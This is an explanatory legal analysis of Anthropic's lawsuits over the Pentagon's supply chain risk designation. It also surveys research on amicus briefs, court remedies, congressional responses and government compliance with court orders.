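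The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. It matters more whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. In the California case, the government had to prove that it would have, because Ninth Circuit law puts the burden on the government once a plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial motive. Judge Lin held that the government had not met that burden. The D.C. Circuit instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the designation, and found that it had not.

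Several of Michael's reasons had nothing to do with the press, which helps the government. But the Pentagon could have stopped using Anthropic without banning Anthropic's customers from dealing with the company. Lin relied on that ban and on Trump's order covering agencies with no security role, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon may well have had a real contractual reason to drop Anthropic and a retaliatory reason to go so much further. Henderson did not reach that question because she thought the statute already decided the case.

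### Notice

Hegseth announced the decision before Anthropic had seen any of the reasons. It received a notice on 4 March but not the determination itself until 19 March, according to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026).

Lin held that this violated due process. The label damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, which was enough to require a fair procedure under the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai* ruling nine days earlier. The government had shown no emergency. She also found that an early chance to reply would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to installed models.

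She found further violations of the procedure for § 3252. The Pentagon had to give Congress an explanation of the alternatives, but its six identical letters to congressional committees contained none. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. Unlike the internal directive on autonomous weapons, these regulations protect suppliers who face exclusion, and Lin enforced them.

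The D.C. Circuit majority treated notice as a smaller problem. Section 4713 lets the secretary delay notice when the matter is urgent, and the majority held that any mistake about urgency was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Because Anthropic had made its case and lost, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also held that the need to act quickly justified acting before hearing from Anthropic.

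The majority's reasoning would make it easy for an agency to skip notice, since officials who have publicly called a decision "final" rarely reverse it. The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency that left no time to send a letter. The government could answer that removing software in wartime is slow and that it needed to start at once. But it had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and could have sent its reasons at any point.

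### How far each court deferred

Both courts said they owed the government deference on national security. The D.C. Circuit majority said national security assessments call for "more deference" than usual. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and saw that as a reason to let officials decide whom to trust.

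Lin wrote that Anthropic would win even under the most deferential review, because she saw no real assessment to defer to. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result, and Lin compared Michael's reasons to the contrived explanation in the census case. At a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

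Katsas and Lin differ mainly over how much suspicion the government's conduct should raise. Katsas wrote that angry rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is legal, and looked instead at the formal reasons. Lin used the rhetoric, the rush and the later emails to decide whether the formal reasons were genuine. Her approach is better at catching a pretext, but it also exposes officials to lawsuits over angry posts even when they had a lawful reason to act.

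### What Anthropic won and lost in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything but rejected its claim that Trump had acted without any legal authority. The Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills on that ground in 1952. Anthropic argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution lets a president ban one company from every agency. Lin held that Anthropic had cited the contracting statutes only in passing, and that exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution.

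The loss made little difference to Anthropic, because the judge blocked the same order on free speech and due process grounds. It could matter more to another company if a president issued the same ban without insults. That company would have much less evidence of retaliation and would have to rely mainly on its right to due process.

The judge also ruled for several agencies. Some, such as the Social Security Administration, had done nothing to carry out Trump's order. Others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had suspended or restricted Claude, but she found that they had not made a final decision, so one of the claims against them failed.

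The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, but it refused to withdraw the ban or agree to an order against it. In the weeks before the March injunction, over a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Although the D.C. Circuit had left Hesai's listing in place, Lin canceled the § 3252 designation because, she explained, the errors here were substantive as well as procedural. She also granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it for a week. Agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

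### Where the appeals stand

The § 4713 designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the panel or all its active judges. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with precedent and with Lin's judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's claim in the petition that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

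The court had announced no decision by late November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split panel and the conflict with another federal court make this case a stronger candidate than most. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

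In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. Bot Mutiny reports that *Wired* expects both cases to take years.

The two judgments are compatible on the statutes, because the statutes define their terms differently. They are much harder to reconcile on retaliation and due process. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on those points, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to hear the dispute.

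### What neither court decided

Anthropic asked the courts to stop the government from punishing it for refusing to take part in autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans. It did not ask them to decide whether the military may use AI for those purposes, and no judge has ruled on that question. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers.

Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could use another company's model for both purposes, as far as the law allows. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked soon afterwards.

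"All lawful uses" is also a loose limit, because there is little law on these uses. Anthropic's two terms mattered because they restricted more than the law did.

The lawsuits affect how much a company risks by insisting on such terms. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier that holds to its limits risks losing its Pentagon business and any defence contractors who use its product in Pentagon work. If Lin's view prevails, it risks only the contract. Either way, the terms are hard to police. If the military had broken Anthropic's terms, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

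## What outside briefs contribute

Fifteen groups filed amicus briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and a fellow at a think tank filed one for the government. Anthropic lost 2 to 1. An amicus brief is usually the easiest way for outsiders to take part in a lawsuit over government AI, because they can file one without the standing that a plaintiff needs.

A group that only files a brief has little control over the case, though. It can't appeal, settle or call witnesses, and it rarely gets to speak in court. In Anthropic's case, the judges heard one lawyer for each side.

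### How to file one

In the federal appeals courts, Rule 29 of the appellate rules sets out the procedure:

1. Get permission. The federal government and the states can file without asking. Everyone else needs either the consent of all the parties or the court's leave. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) had consent. The App Association's *Motion of ACT* (2026), from a trade group for software developers, is an example of asking the court instead. A motion like this has to explain the group's interest and why its brief would help.
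2. Disclose who was behind the brief. It must say whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and whether a party helped pay for it.
3. Keep it to half the length of a party's main brief, which normally means 6,500 words. The ACLU's final brief for Anthropic had 6,496.
4. File on time, usually within seven days of the party's own brief. The D.C. Circuit was in a hurry and made Anthropic and its supporters file on the same day.

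The D.C. Circuit also expects groups on the same side to file a joint brief where they can, and a group that files alone must certify why. When a losing party asks for a rehearing, private groups need the court's permission to file, even if they have the parties' consent.

District courts have no national rule on outside briefs, so each judge decides whether to accept them. The Supreme Court stopped requiring permission to file them in 2023. In August 2024, the committee that drafts the appellate rules proposed stricter requirements, which would end filing by the parties' consent and make groups disclose more about their funding. Consent was still enough in April 2026, when most of Anthropic's supporters relied on it to file.

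### Law, facts and signals

An outside brief occasionally changes the law. Cleveland police searched Dollree Mapp's home illegally in 1957 and found books they considered obscene. Her lawyers argued mainly about the obscenity law. In a short passage of its amicus brief, the ACLU asked the Supreme Court to overrule the decision that let state prosecutors use illegally seized evidence, and the Court did so in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). Such cases are rare because judges normally refuse to decide questions the parties haven't raised.

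More often, a brief draws on experience that the parties lack. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), retired generals and admirals told the Supreme Court that the armed forces needed a racially diverse officer corps and could not get one without considering race in admissions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted their brief when she upheld a law school's admissions policy. Twenty years later, the Court ruled against such policies but left military academies out of its decision.

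A brief also shows that somebody cares enough to pay for it, which probably matters most when a court is choosing which cases to hear. Gregory Caldeira and John Wright studied petitions from the Supreme Court's 1982 term in *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the U.S. Supreme Court* (1988). When lower courts disagreed or the federal government was asking for review, a single supporting brief raised the chance that the Court would take the case by 40 to 50 percent. Briefs urging the Court not to take a case also raised the chance that it would, apparently because they too showed that the case was important.

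### What the studies found

Most of the research concerns the Supreme Court. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000), Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill compared how often each side won with and without outside support in more than 6,000 cases from 1946 to 1995. The number of briefs grew by more than 800 percent over that period. Support seemed to help respondents, who are defending the lower court's ruling, more than petitioners. A side with one or two briefs did somewhat better if the other side had none, but having a larger lead in briefs didn't improve its chances further. Briefs that the justices cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than briefs they didn't cite.

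These differences were modest. Kearney and Merrill also mostly compared win rates, which can't separate the effect of a brief from the effect of the kind of case that attracts briefs.

Paul Collins's *Friends of the Supreme Court* (2008) analyzes each justice's votes from the 1946 to 2001 terms, controlling for factors such as the justice's politics. Justices were more likely to vote for the side with more outside briefs, including some justices who leaned the other way. More briefs also made justices more likely to write separate opinions. But a justice's politics predicted the vote much better than the briefs did.

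In *Quality Over Quantity* (2013), Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dino Christenson and Matthew Hitt asked whether it matters who signs a brief. They looked at which groups had signed briefs together between 1946 and 2001, and treated a group as powerful if it had many ties to other well-connected groups. When the two sides had about the same number of briefs, support from powerful groups helped. When one side had many more, it made very little difference. A weakness of this measure is that a retired general who signs only one brief has almost no connections, even though a judge may especially want to hear from that person.

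The federal government has the best record of any outside party that files briefs. When the Solicitor General, who represents the government at the Supreme Court, files an amicus brief, the side that brief supports wins roughly three times out of four. Someone suing the government can't get that help.

Votes are a crude measure of influence, so Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner compared wording in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (2015). They ran plagiarism-detection software on briefs and majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms. Justices borrowed more from briefs that were clearly written, came from certain kinds of filers, took positions the justices agreed with ideologically, or repeated material found elsewhere in the case. The last result seems to conflict with the usual advice to say something new, but it may only mean that the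 brief and the opinion quoted the same statute or precedent.

There is less research on the appeals courts, where most cases about government AI will end. Collins and Wendy Martinek's *Friends of the Circuits* (2010) covers decisions from 1997 to 2002. Briefs supporting the side that had appealed improved its chances, but briefs for the other side had no detectable effect. This is the reverse of what Kearney and Merrill found at the Supreme Court. Unlike the appeals courts, the Supreme Court picks its cases, often in order to reverse, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to put much weight on either result.

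The people who read the briefs give more consistent answers. Kelly Lynch interviewed 70 former Supreme Court clerks for *Best Friends?* (2004). The clerks said outside briefs helped most in technical cases, but complained that many repeated the parties' arguments. Linda Sandstrom Simard surveyed federal judges at all three levels for *An Empirical Study of Amici Curiae in Federal Court* (2008), and the judges particularly valued legal arguments that the parties had left out. Clerks and judges may not know what influenced them, though, and may be reluctant to admit being swayed by a famous name.

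### Why groups' choices distort the results

Outside groups choose where to file, which is a problem for all the studies of win rates. Suppose there are 100 cases. In 50 of them the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning, and in the other 50 only 30 percent. Outside groups file briefs for the plaintiff in 40 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, and the briefs have no effect. Plaintiffs with briefs will win 31 of their 50 cases (62 percent) and plaintiffs without them will win 19 of 50 (38 percent), so the briefs will appear to work very well.

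The distortion can also go the other way. If groups rush to help when their side is in trouble, their briefs will look useless or even harmful when they actually do some good. A famous case will attract briefs on both sides whatever its merits.

Groups also don't always decide on their own to file briefs. In *The Amicus Machine* (2016), Allison Orr Larsen and Neal Devins describe how specialist Supreme Court lawyers recruit suitable supporters and coordinate what each one says. A party that can afford such lawyers also gets better arguments from them, so some of the apparent benefit of outside briefs may come from having good lawyers. Researchers can control for a justice's politics, but they have no good measure of how strong a legal argument is.

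Comparing the text of briefs and opinions avoids part of this problem, because it shows that the opinion used material from the brief. But a judge who has already decided the case may look for a useful quotation.

### Facts that nobody has tested

The author of an amicus brief isn't cross-examined as a trial witness is, and the brief often arrives when the other side has little chance left to answer it. According to Larsen's *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), Supreme Court justices cited outside briefs for claims of fact 124 times between 2008 and 2013, and some of those claims had very poor sources. In a 2011 case about background checks at NASA, Justice Samuel Alito relied on a brief that gave no source for its claim that more than 88 percent of American companies check their employees' backgrounds.

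A more recent mistake comes from the 2023 case on university admissions. An association of medical colleges cited a study of births in Florida, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson repeated the association's claim in her dissent, writing that having a Black doctor more than doubles the likelihood that a high-risk Black newborn will live. That can't be right, because the great majority of such babies survive whoever treats them. The study had reported a smaller gap in death rates. In *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality* (2024), George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalysed the data and found that the effect largely disappeared once they accounted for babies with very low birth weights.

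The same thing could easily happen in AI cases, and Larsen's criticism applies to both sides. A vendor's accuracy figure, or a critic's error rate from an older version of the software, looks authoritative in a brief, and a judge has no easy way to check it.

### Fifteen briefs to one in Washington

Anthropic's supporters filed twice in the D.C. Circuit. Twelve groups filed in March, when the company was asking the court to suspend the supply chain risk designation. All twelve filed again in April, when the court was considering whether the designation was legal, and three more joined them. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists the fifteen:

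- Former officials: the former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, with the Institute for Security and Technology; former service secretaries and retired senior officers; former national security officials; and 149 former judges, with the Democracy Defenders Fund.
- The technology world: employees of OpenAI and Google; four trade associations, including TechNet (2026); the App Association; and a coalition of think tanks, writers and investors led by the Foundation for American Innovation.
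- Civil liberties groups: the ACLU (2026) with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) with four allies, among them the Cato Institute.
- Everyone else: Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), the Faith Family Technology Network, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a business association with a group of investors, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

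The list is unusually broad, with free-market groups and the American Federation of Teachers on the same side. The OpenAI and Google employees are perhaps the most striking signatories because they work for Anthropic's competitors, but they signed in their personal capacities. Neither company filed in its own name, and no state filed.

The only outside brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. He has since criticised Judge Lin's ruling in California on much the same grounds in a statement for the institute, though he agrees with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

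The D.C. Circuit's docket gives some idea of how much the fifteen outside briefs could have added. The fourteen that list a word count total about 60,000 words, nearly five times the length of Anthropic's opening brief. Several had hardly changed since March. The brief from the OpenAI and Google employees had 3,282 words both times, and the App Association's had 2,103, but the trade associations more than doubled the length of theirs.

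Nine of the fifteen also filed before Anthropic did that day. They may have seen a draft of its argument, which is normal and allowed, but any group that hadn't could only guess what the argument would leave out.

The result of one case can't show whether the briefs failed. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), fourteen outside briefs urged the Supreme Court to keep conversations with psychotherapists confidential, none opposed it, and the Court agreed. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that no self-interested organisation is devoted to "pursuit of the truth in the federal courts". We can't know how *Jaffee* would have come out without those briefs, or whether Anthropic would have lost 3 to 0 without its fifteen.

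Judge Henderson's votes show how hard it is to tell what outside briefs contribute. She was on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, and she dissented in Anthropic's favour in September. In between, the court received three new outside briefs, but it also received full arguments from both sides, held a hearing, and ordered two rounds of extra briefing from the parties. The legal test was also different, because a company asking for a stay has to show more than that it is probably right.

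The lopsided count of briefs fits the research reasonably well. Kearney and Merrill would not expect a fifteenth brief to add anything, and Box-Steffensmeier and her colleagues would not expect famous signatures to matter when one side has nearly all the briefs. Collins's results, and his results with Martinek, would have pointed to an advantage for Anthropic.

The majority decided the case as it did because it held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. If that is so, a brief from former service secretaries who would have weighed them differently doesn't help much. Judges defer to officials partly because they are accountable for the decision, which retired officials are not. Such a brief would probably be more useful to a judge who already doubted the government's explanation.

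The outside briefs also seem to have done little in April to persuade the D.C. Circuit that the dispute affected anyone else. In its order refusing the stay, the court gave eight of the twelve groups permission to file, which the other four didn't need, but it described the harm on Anthropic's side as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

### What the California judge used

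In her August judgment in the Northern District of California, Judge Lin used only two outside briefs, both for the same purpose. Four passages in the order cite either the trade associations or a group of 38 people who work on AI at major companies. The associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and members who feared they could be next. The AI workers said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

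To win a free speech claim, a plaintiff has to show that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Lin wrote that the briefs "reinforce this conclusion", but the government hadn't disputed the point, so the briefs weren't needed to establish it. They may have helped a little more with the remedy, which the government did dispute. When Lin explained why Anthropic needed a permanent injunction, she referred back to the part of her order that quotes the briefs.

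For everything else, the judge relied on the parties' evidence: the Pentagon's file, the emails between Amodei and Michael, and sworn statements from Anthropic's staff. She based her finding that the company can't access a model once it is installed on statements by its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. An outside engineer's brief could not have supported this finding as well, because an amicus brief isn't evidence.

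Lin did not mention the *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which EFF filed in June with FIRE, Cato and two other groups, although free speech was central to the case. She may still have used it, because judges often take an idea from a brief and cite only the precedent it led them to. Nobody outside her chambers can tell whether she did.

### When a brief is worth filing

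Appeals judges have disagreed about when to accept briefs from outsiders. In 1997 Judge Richard Posner rejected a brief that repeated a party's arguments, and he called such filings an abuse. He would accept one mainly from a group with information the parties' lawyers couldn't provide, or where a party had poor representation or none. In 2002 Samuel Alito, then an appeals judge, argued for letting nearly everyone file, since a judge can easily stop reading a bad brief. Courts are now closer to Alito's view, so the risk for most groups is that the court will ignore their brief.

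In a case about government AI, the most useful things an outsider can supply are these:

- Specific effects on people who aren't in the case. Lin quoted the trade associations because they knew what had happened to their members. A benefits lawyer could similarly describe what a scoring system did to fifty clients.
- An explanation of the technology that a judge can check, with published sources, the version tested and the conditions of the test. It should include results that hurt the side it supports.
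- What a ruling would do in the next case. The parties want to win, and may not care whether the rule they propose would also cover a hospital's software or another company's model.
- A narrower way to decide. A judge who is reluctant to question the military may still be willing to hold that officials skipped a required step.

Someone with first-hand knowledge of a disputed fact should usually offer the party they support a sworn statement instead of filing an outside brief. They should do this early, in the trial court, because appeals judges are mostly limited to the evidence already in the record.

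A brief doesn't help a court if it argues a question the court isn't deciding. The D.C. Circuit had to decide what "manipulate" means in a procurement statute and why the Pentagon acted, while the theologians wanted to address the important but separate question of whether a machine may morally choose whom to kill. The judges also turned away a one-page filing from an individual and a brief from the Human Flag Association that arrived two weeks after oral argument.

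The number of briefs on each side also matters. A sixteenth brief for Anthropic would have competed with fifteen others for a clerk's attention, while a second brief for the government would have competed with only one. Groups that agree with the Pentagon about who should control military AI missed an opportunity, though they may have thought the government's lawyers didn't need help.

The rehearing petition is probably a better time for Anthropic's supporters to file than the original appeal was, because the full court can take a case on the ground that it is exceptionally important. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Panetta, the former security officials and the theologians all filed again in October. They argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching. Neither argument bears much on whether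 the panel misread the statute. A better brief at this stage would come from a company that has dropped a limit on how the military may use its model because it feared getting the same label.

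## What court orders change, and how governments respond

Anthropic won nearly everything it asked for in California in August 2026, but it still can't sell Claude to the Pentagon because the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a separate designation and later upheld it. The effect of a win depends on the wording of the order and on what officials and Congress do next.

### Choosing a remedy

Plaintiffs state in the complaint what they want, and the judge can give them less. The main options are:

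- A preliminary injunction is the fastest remedy (Anthropic got one in 17 days), but the judge may make the plaintiff put up money in case the order proves wrong.
- Vacatur works well against a formal agency decision such as a blacklisting. It is useless when an analyst simply starts following a model's suggestions, because there is no decision to cancel.
- A declaration states that a practice is illegal but orders nobody to do anything. Judges may find it easier to grant against the military, and the plaintiff can ask for an injunction later if officials ignore it.
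- Damages pay for past harm. They are rarely available against the federal government, and the practice can continue.
- A settlement can include terms that a judge would probably not have ordered, such as Detroit's audit of its old face recognition cases.

Settlements also depend on the government's continued cooperation. In 2022 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) settled a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in the Chicago area. A judge later found that the agency had "unequivocally ceased compliance" with the agreement.

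### Whales and the four-part test

Environmental groups sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California because it had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The trial judge first banned the sonar from the exercises. After an appeals court found that too broad, she allowed it under six restrictions. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

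1. They will probably win the case.
2. They will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships favours them.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had found that the Navy probably broke the law, and had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a possibility was not enough. He added that even likely harm to the whales would not have changed the result, because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. The Court therefore never decided whether the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that the Navy, in its own assessment, had predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals.

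Roberts also noted that the groups' claim was about a missing study, which was a poor reason to restrict the training. A plaintiff who proves that the Pentagon skipped a required test of a targeting model will face the same objection. They should probably ask the judge to order the test by a set date, and ask for a shutdown only as a fallback. The military might then use the untested model for months, but a judge is much more likely to order a test than a shutdown.

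The Navy had challenged only two of the six restrictions. It accepted the other four, including a ban on using the sonar within 12 miles of the coast, so the groups secured some limits despite their well-known loss in the case.

### Who an injunction protects

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some babies born in the United States. Judges in three cases blocked the order for the whole country. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that such "universal" injunctions probably go beyond the powers Congress gave the courts in 1789. A judge may give "complete relief" to the plaintiffs, but other people may benefit only incidentally.

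The government reasonably complained that it had to win every lawsuit over a policy, while its opponents needed only one of several hundred trial judges to stop the policy everywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* counts 86 cases with nationwide injunctions in Trump's first term, 28 under President Biden and 25 in the first hundred days of Trump's second term.

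Sohoni's *In CASA You Missed It* (2026) argues that the ruling is much narrower than the administration says. She filed a brief against the government in the case, so she isn't neutral, but the opinion supports her on the main points. The justices expressly declined to decide whether courts can still vacate an agency's decision for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). They also did not restrict class actions, and a judge in New Hampshire soon used one to block the citizenship order again.

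The Court barely explained what counts as complete relief. It gave the example of a neighbour's loud music, which a judge can't silence for one house only. When the citizenship case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the states persuaded it that only a nationwide order would protect them, because families move between states.

With some AI systems, an order protecting one person would also protect others. For example, a judge can't easily have a fixed camera switched off for only one passer-by. An order not to scan certain people with Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app, would be hard to follow because an agent would have to identify people before knowing whom not to scan. With benefits software, however, a state can easily calculate one person's budget by hand and keep using the formula for everyone else, so people suing over such a system should bring a class action or ask for vacatur.

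### When Congress steps in

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. The following month, customers sued AT&T for helping the agency. Their best evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described a locked room in San Francisco with equipment that copied internet traffic. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting v. AT&T* on state secrets grounds, and the government and AT&T appealed.

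Congress acted before the appeals court ruled. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which also created section 702 surveillance, required judges to dismiss suits like this one if the attorney general certified certain facts. One was that the company had written assurances that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was legal. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2012, so no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

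Supporters of the act argued that a company that trusts a written government request in an emergency should not have to pay for it, and that companies would otherwise refuse such requests in the future. That is a fair reason to spare AT&T a huge bill, but a weaker reason to leave the legal question unanswered. Suppliers of military AI could ask Congress for the same protection if a lawsuit against one of them seemed likely to succeed.

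In 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. President Obama signed it less than four weeks after the Second Circuit ruled that the collection was illegal, but the ruling was probably not the main reason for the Act. The law behind the programme was about to expire, Obama had proposed ending bulk collection more than a year earlier, and the House had already passed one version of the bill in 2014. The judges had declined to stop the programme because Congress was debating it.

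Under the new law the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court-approved search term to get them. In 2017 the agency still collected more than 534 million call records, including many duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting three years of records because the companies had sent it some it had no right to have. The lawsuit and the new law had only narrowed the program, but the NSA then stopped using it because of its cost and technical problems, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

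### New versions of an old decision

An agency that loses can often make the same decision again with better documentation. Judges blocked Trump's first ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries within days in early 2017. A second version in March exempted permanent residents and dropped a preference for religious minorities, but judges blocked most of that too. The government's lawyers could see what to fix from the judges' objections to both bans, and a third version followed in September after a worldwide review. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court upheld this version, which the American Constitution Society (2019) described as the president's third attempt at the same goal.

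The second version also shows how a change of policy can end a case. Its temporary restrictions expired while the Supreme Court was preparing to hear the challenges. In October 2017 the Court declared those cases moot and vacated two appeals court rulings against the ban, which left the plaintiffs without a precedent.

Courts don't always dismiss a case when the government reverses the action being challenged. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. By then the two sides had been in court for more than ten years, mostly arguing about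 whether the case could continue.

*Fikre* should help people whom an AI system has flagged, since an agency can easily delete one plaintiff's flag and keep using the system. To have the case dismissed as moot, the agency would need to show that the flag won't come back with the next software update.

### Late and partial compliance

Evidence since 2025 weakens most lawyers' earlier assumption that federal agencies obey court orders, if sometimes slowly. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reports an Associated Press review of lawsuits over policy in the first 15 months of Trump's second term. Judges found that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 of the lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had blocked an administration action. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31.

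Some of these disputes were about evasion more than open refusal. Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from making disaster money depend on states' help with immigration enforcement. DHS kept the condition on some grants, to take effect if a higher court overturned his order. Smith called this "ham-handed". In another case, a judge stopped the Education Department from ending grants for school psychologists. The department initially approved only six months of money, and some schools sent out layoff notices. The department says the order didn't cover the length of the grants, and the judge had not ruled by May.

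The White House says it complies with lawful rulings, and higher courts sided with it at least partly in 15 of the 31 cases. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, argues that officials would be losing those appeals if they were really defying judges. But a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court lifts it, even if the order turns out to be wrong. The claim that the White House's conduct is unprecedented is harder to check, because it relies on the memories of scholars and former judges rather than a similar count for earlier presidents.

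A separate and larger set of cases concerns habeas corpus, in which a detained person asks a judge to order their release. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, found violations in 300 immigration cases by April. In the worst eight, the government deported people despite an order not to. The most common violation, in 143 cases, was a late or missing document. Judges eventually got the government to comply in almost all 300 cases, usually by threatening contempt. They rarely made a contempt finding and did not punish the individuals responsible.

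*1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) raised the total to 1,444 in December. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation*, first published in 2025, used a separate tracker and counted at least 740 cases as of June 2026. Both figures are totals rather than rates, and they grow partly because researchers get better at finding cases. Nearly two-thirds of the original 300 cases came from Minnesota, where immigration agents ran a large operation and a judge had compiled his own list.

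Officials can also defeat a court order by delaying. In several cases, they took so long to arrange the return of people the government had wrongly deported that the order became pointless, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE slow walks and fails to comply with court orders*.

Violations of a court order would be harder to detect in an AI case, because a plaintiff can't see whether an analyst ran a search, while a prisoner's lawyer knows whether the prisoner is free. Even in the habeas cases, some violations in New Jersey were discovered only because a judge made the government list them.

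An automated system can break a court order without anyone choosing to defy the judge, as one at the NSA did for almost three years. From 2006, the secret surveillance court let the agency search its phone records only with numbers that it had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009, the Justice Department admitted that an automatic alert system had been checking new records against 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The NSA later said that no single person there had fully understood the system's technical design.

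Judges have limited ways to punish an agency. In a 2018 study of contempt cases against federal agencies, Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that higher courts nearly always blocked the penalties. He also found that officials tried hard to avoid the embarrassment of a contempt finding, but this deterrent works only if officials care about being embarrassed.

### Changes that no judge ordered

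Lawsuits may also change policy without a ruling. Deeks (2013), in *The Observer Effect*, argues that officials who expect a court to examine a security policy often soften it first, hoping that the judge will then leave it alone. Her examples include:

- In 2004, on the day its Supreme Court brief was due, the government created yearly reviews for Guantánamo prisoners, and it described them in the brief.
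- In September 2009, just before filing a brief about prisoners at the Bagram base in Afghanistan, it gave them more ways to challenge their detention. A Defense Department official told *The New York Times* that the government hoped to show the judges that its reviews were sound.
- Also in September 2009, the attorney general tightened the rules for claiming state secrets. Five months earlier, three judges had rejected such a claim in the *Jeppesen* case. The government won when a larger panel reheard it, and the new rules stayed.

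Deeks doesn't think filing a suit is always enough to change what the government does. In her view, something must first make judicial review look likely, the outcome must be uncertain, and officials must expect more cases of the same kind. Courts therefore have to rule against the government now and then to keep the threat credible. She expects no effect on decisions to go to war, because officials are confident that no court will hear a challenge.

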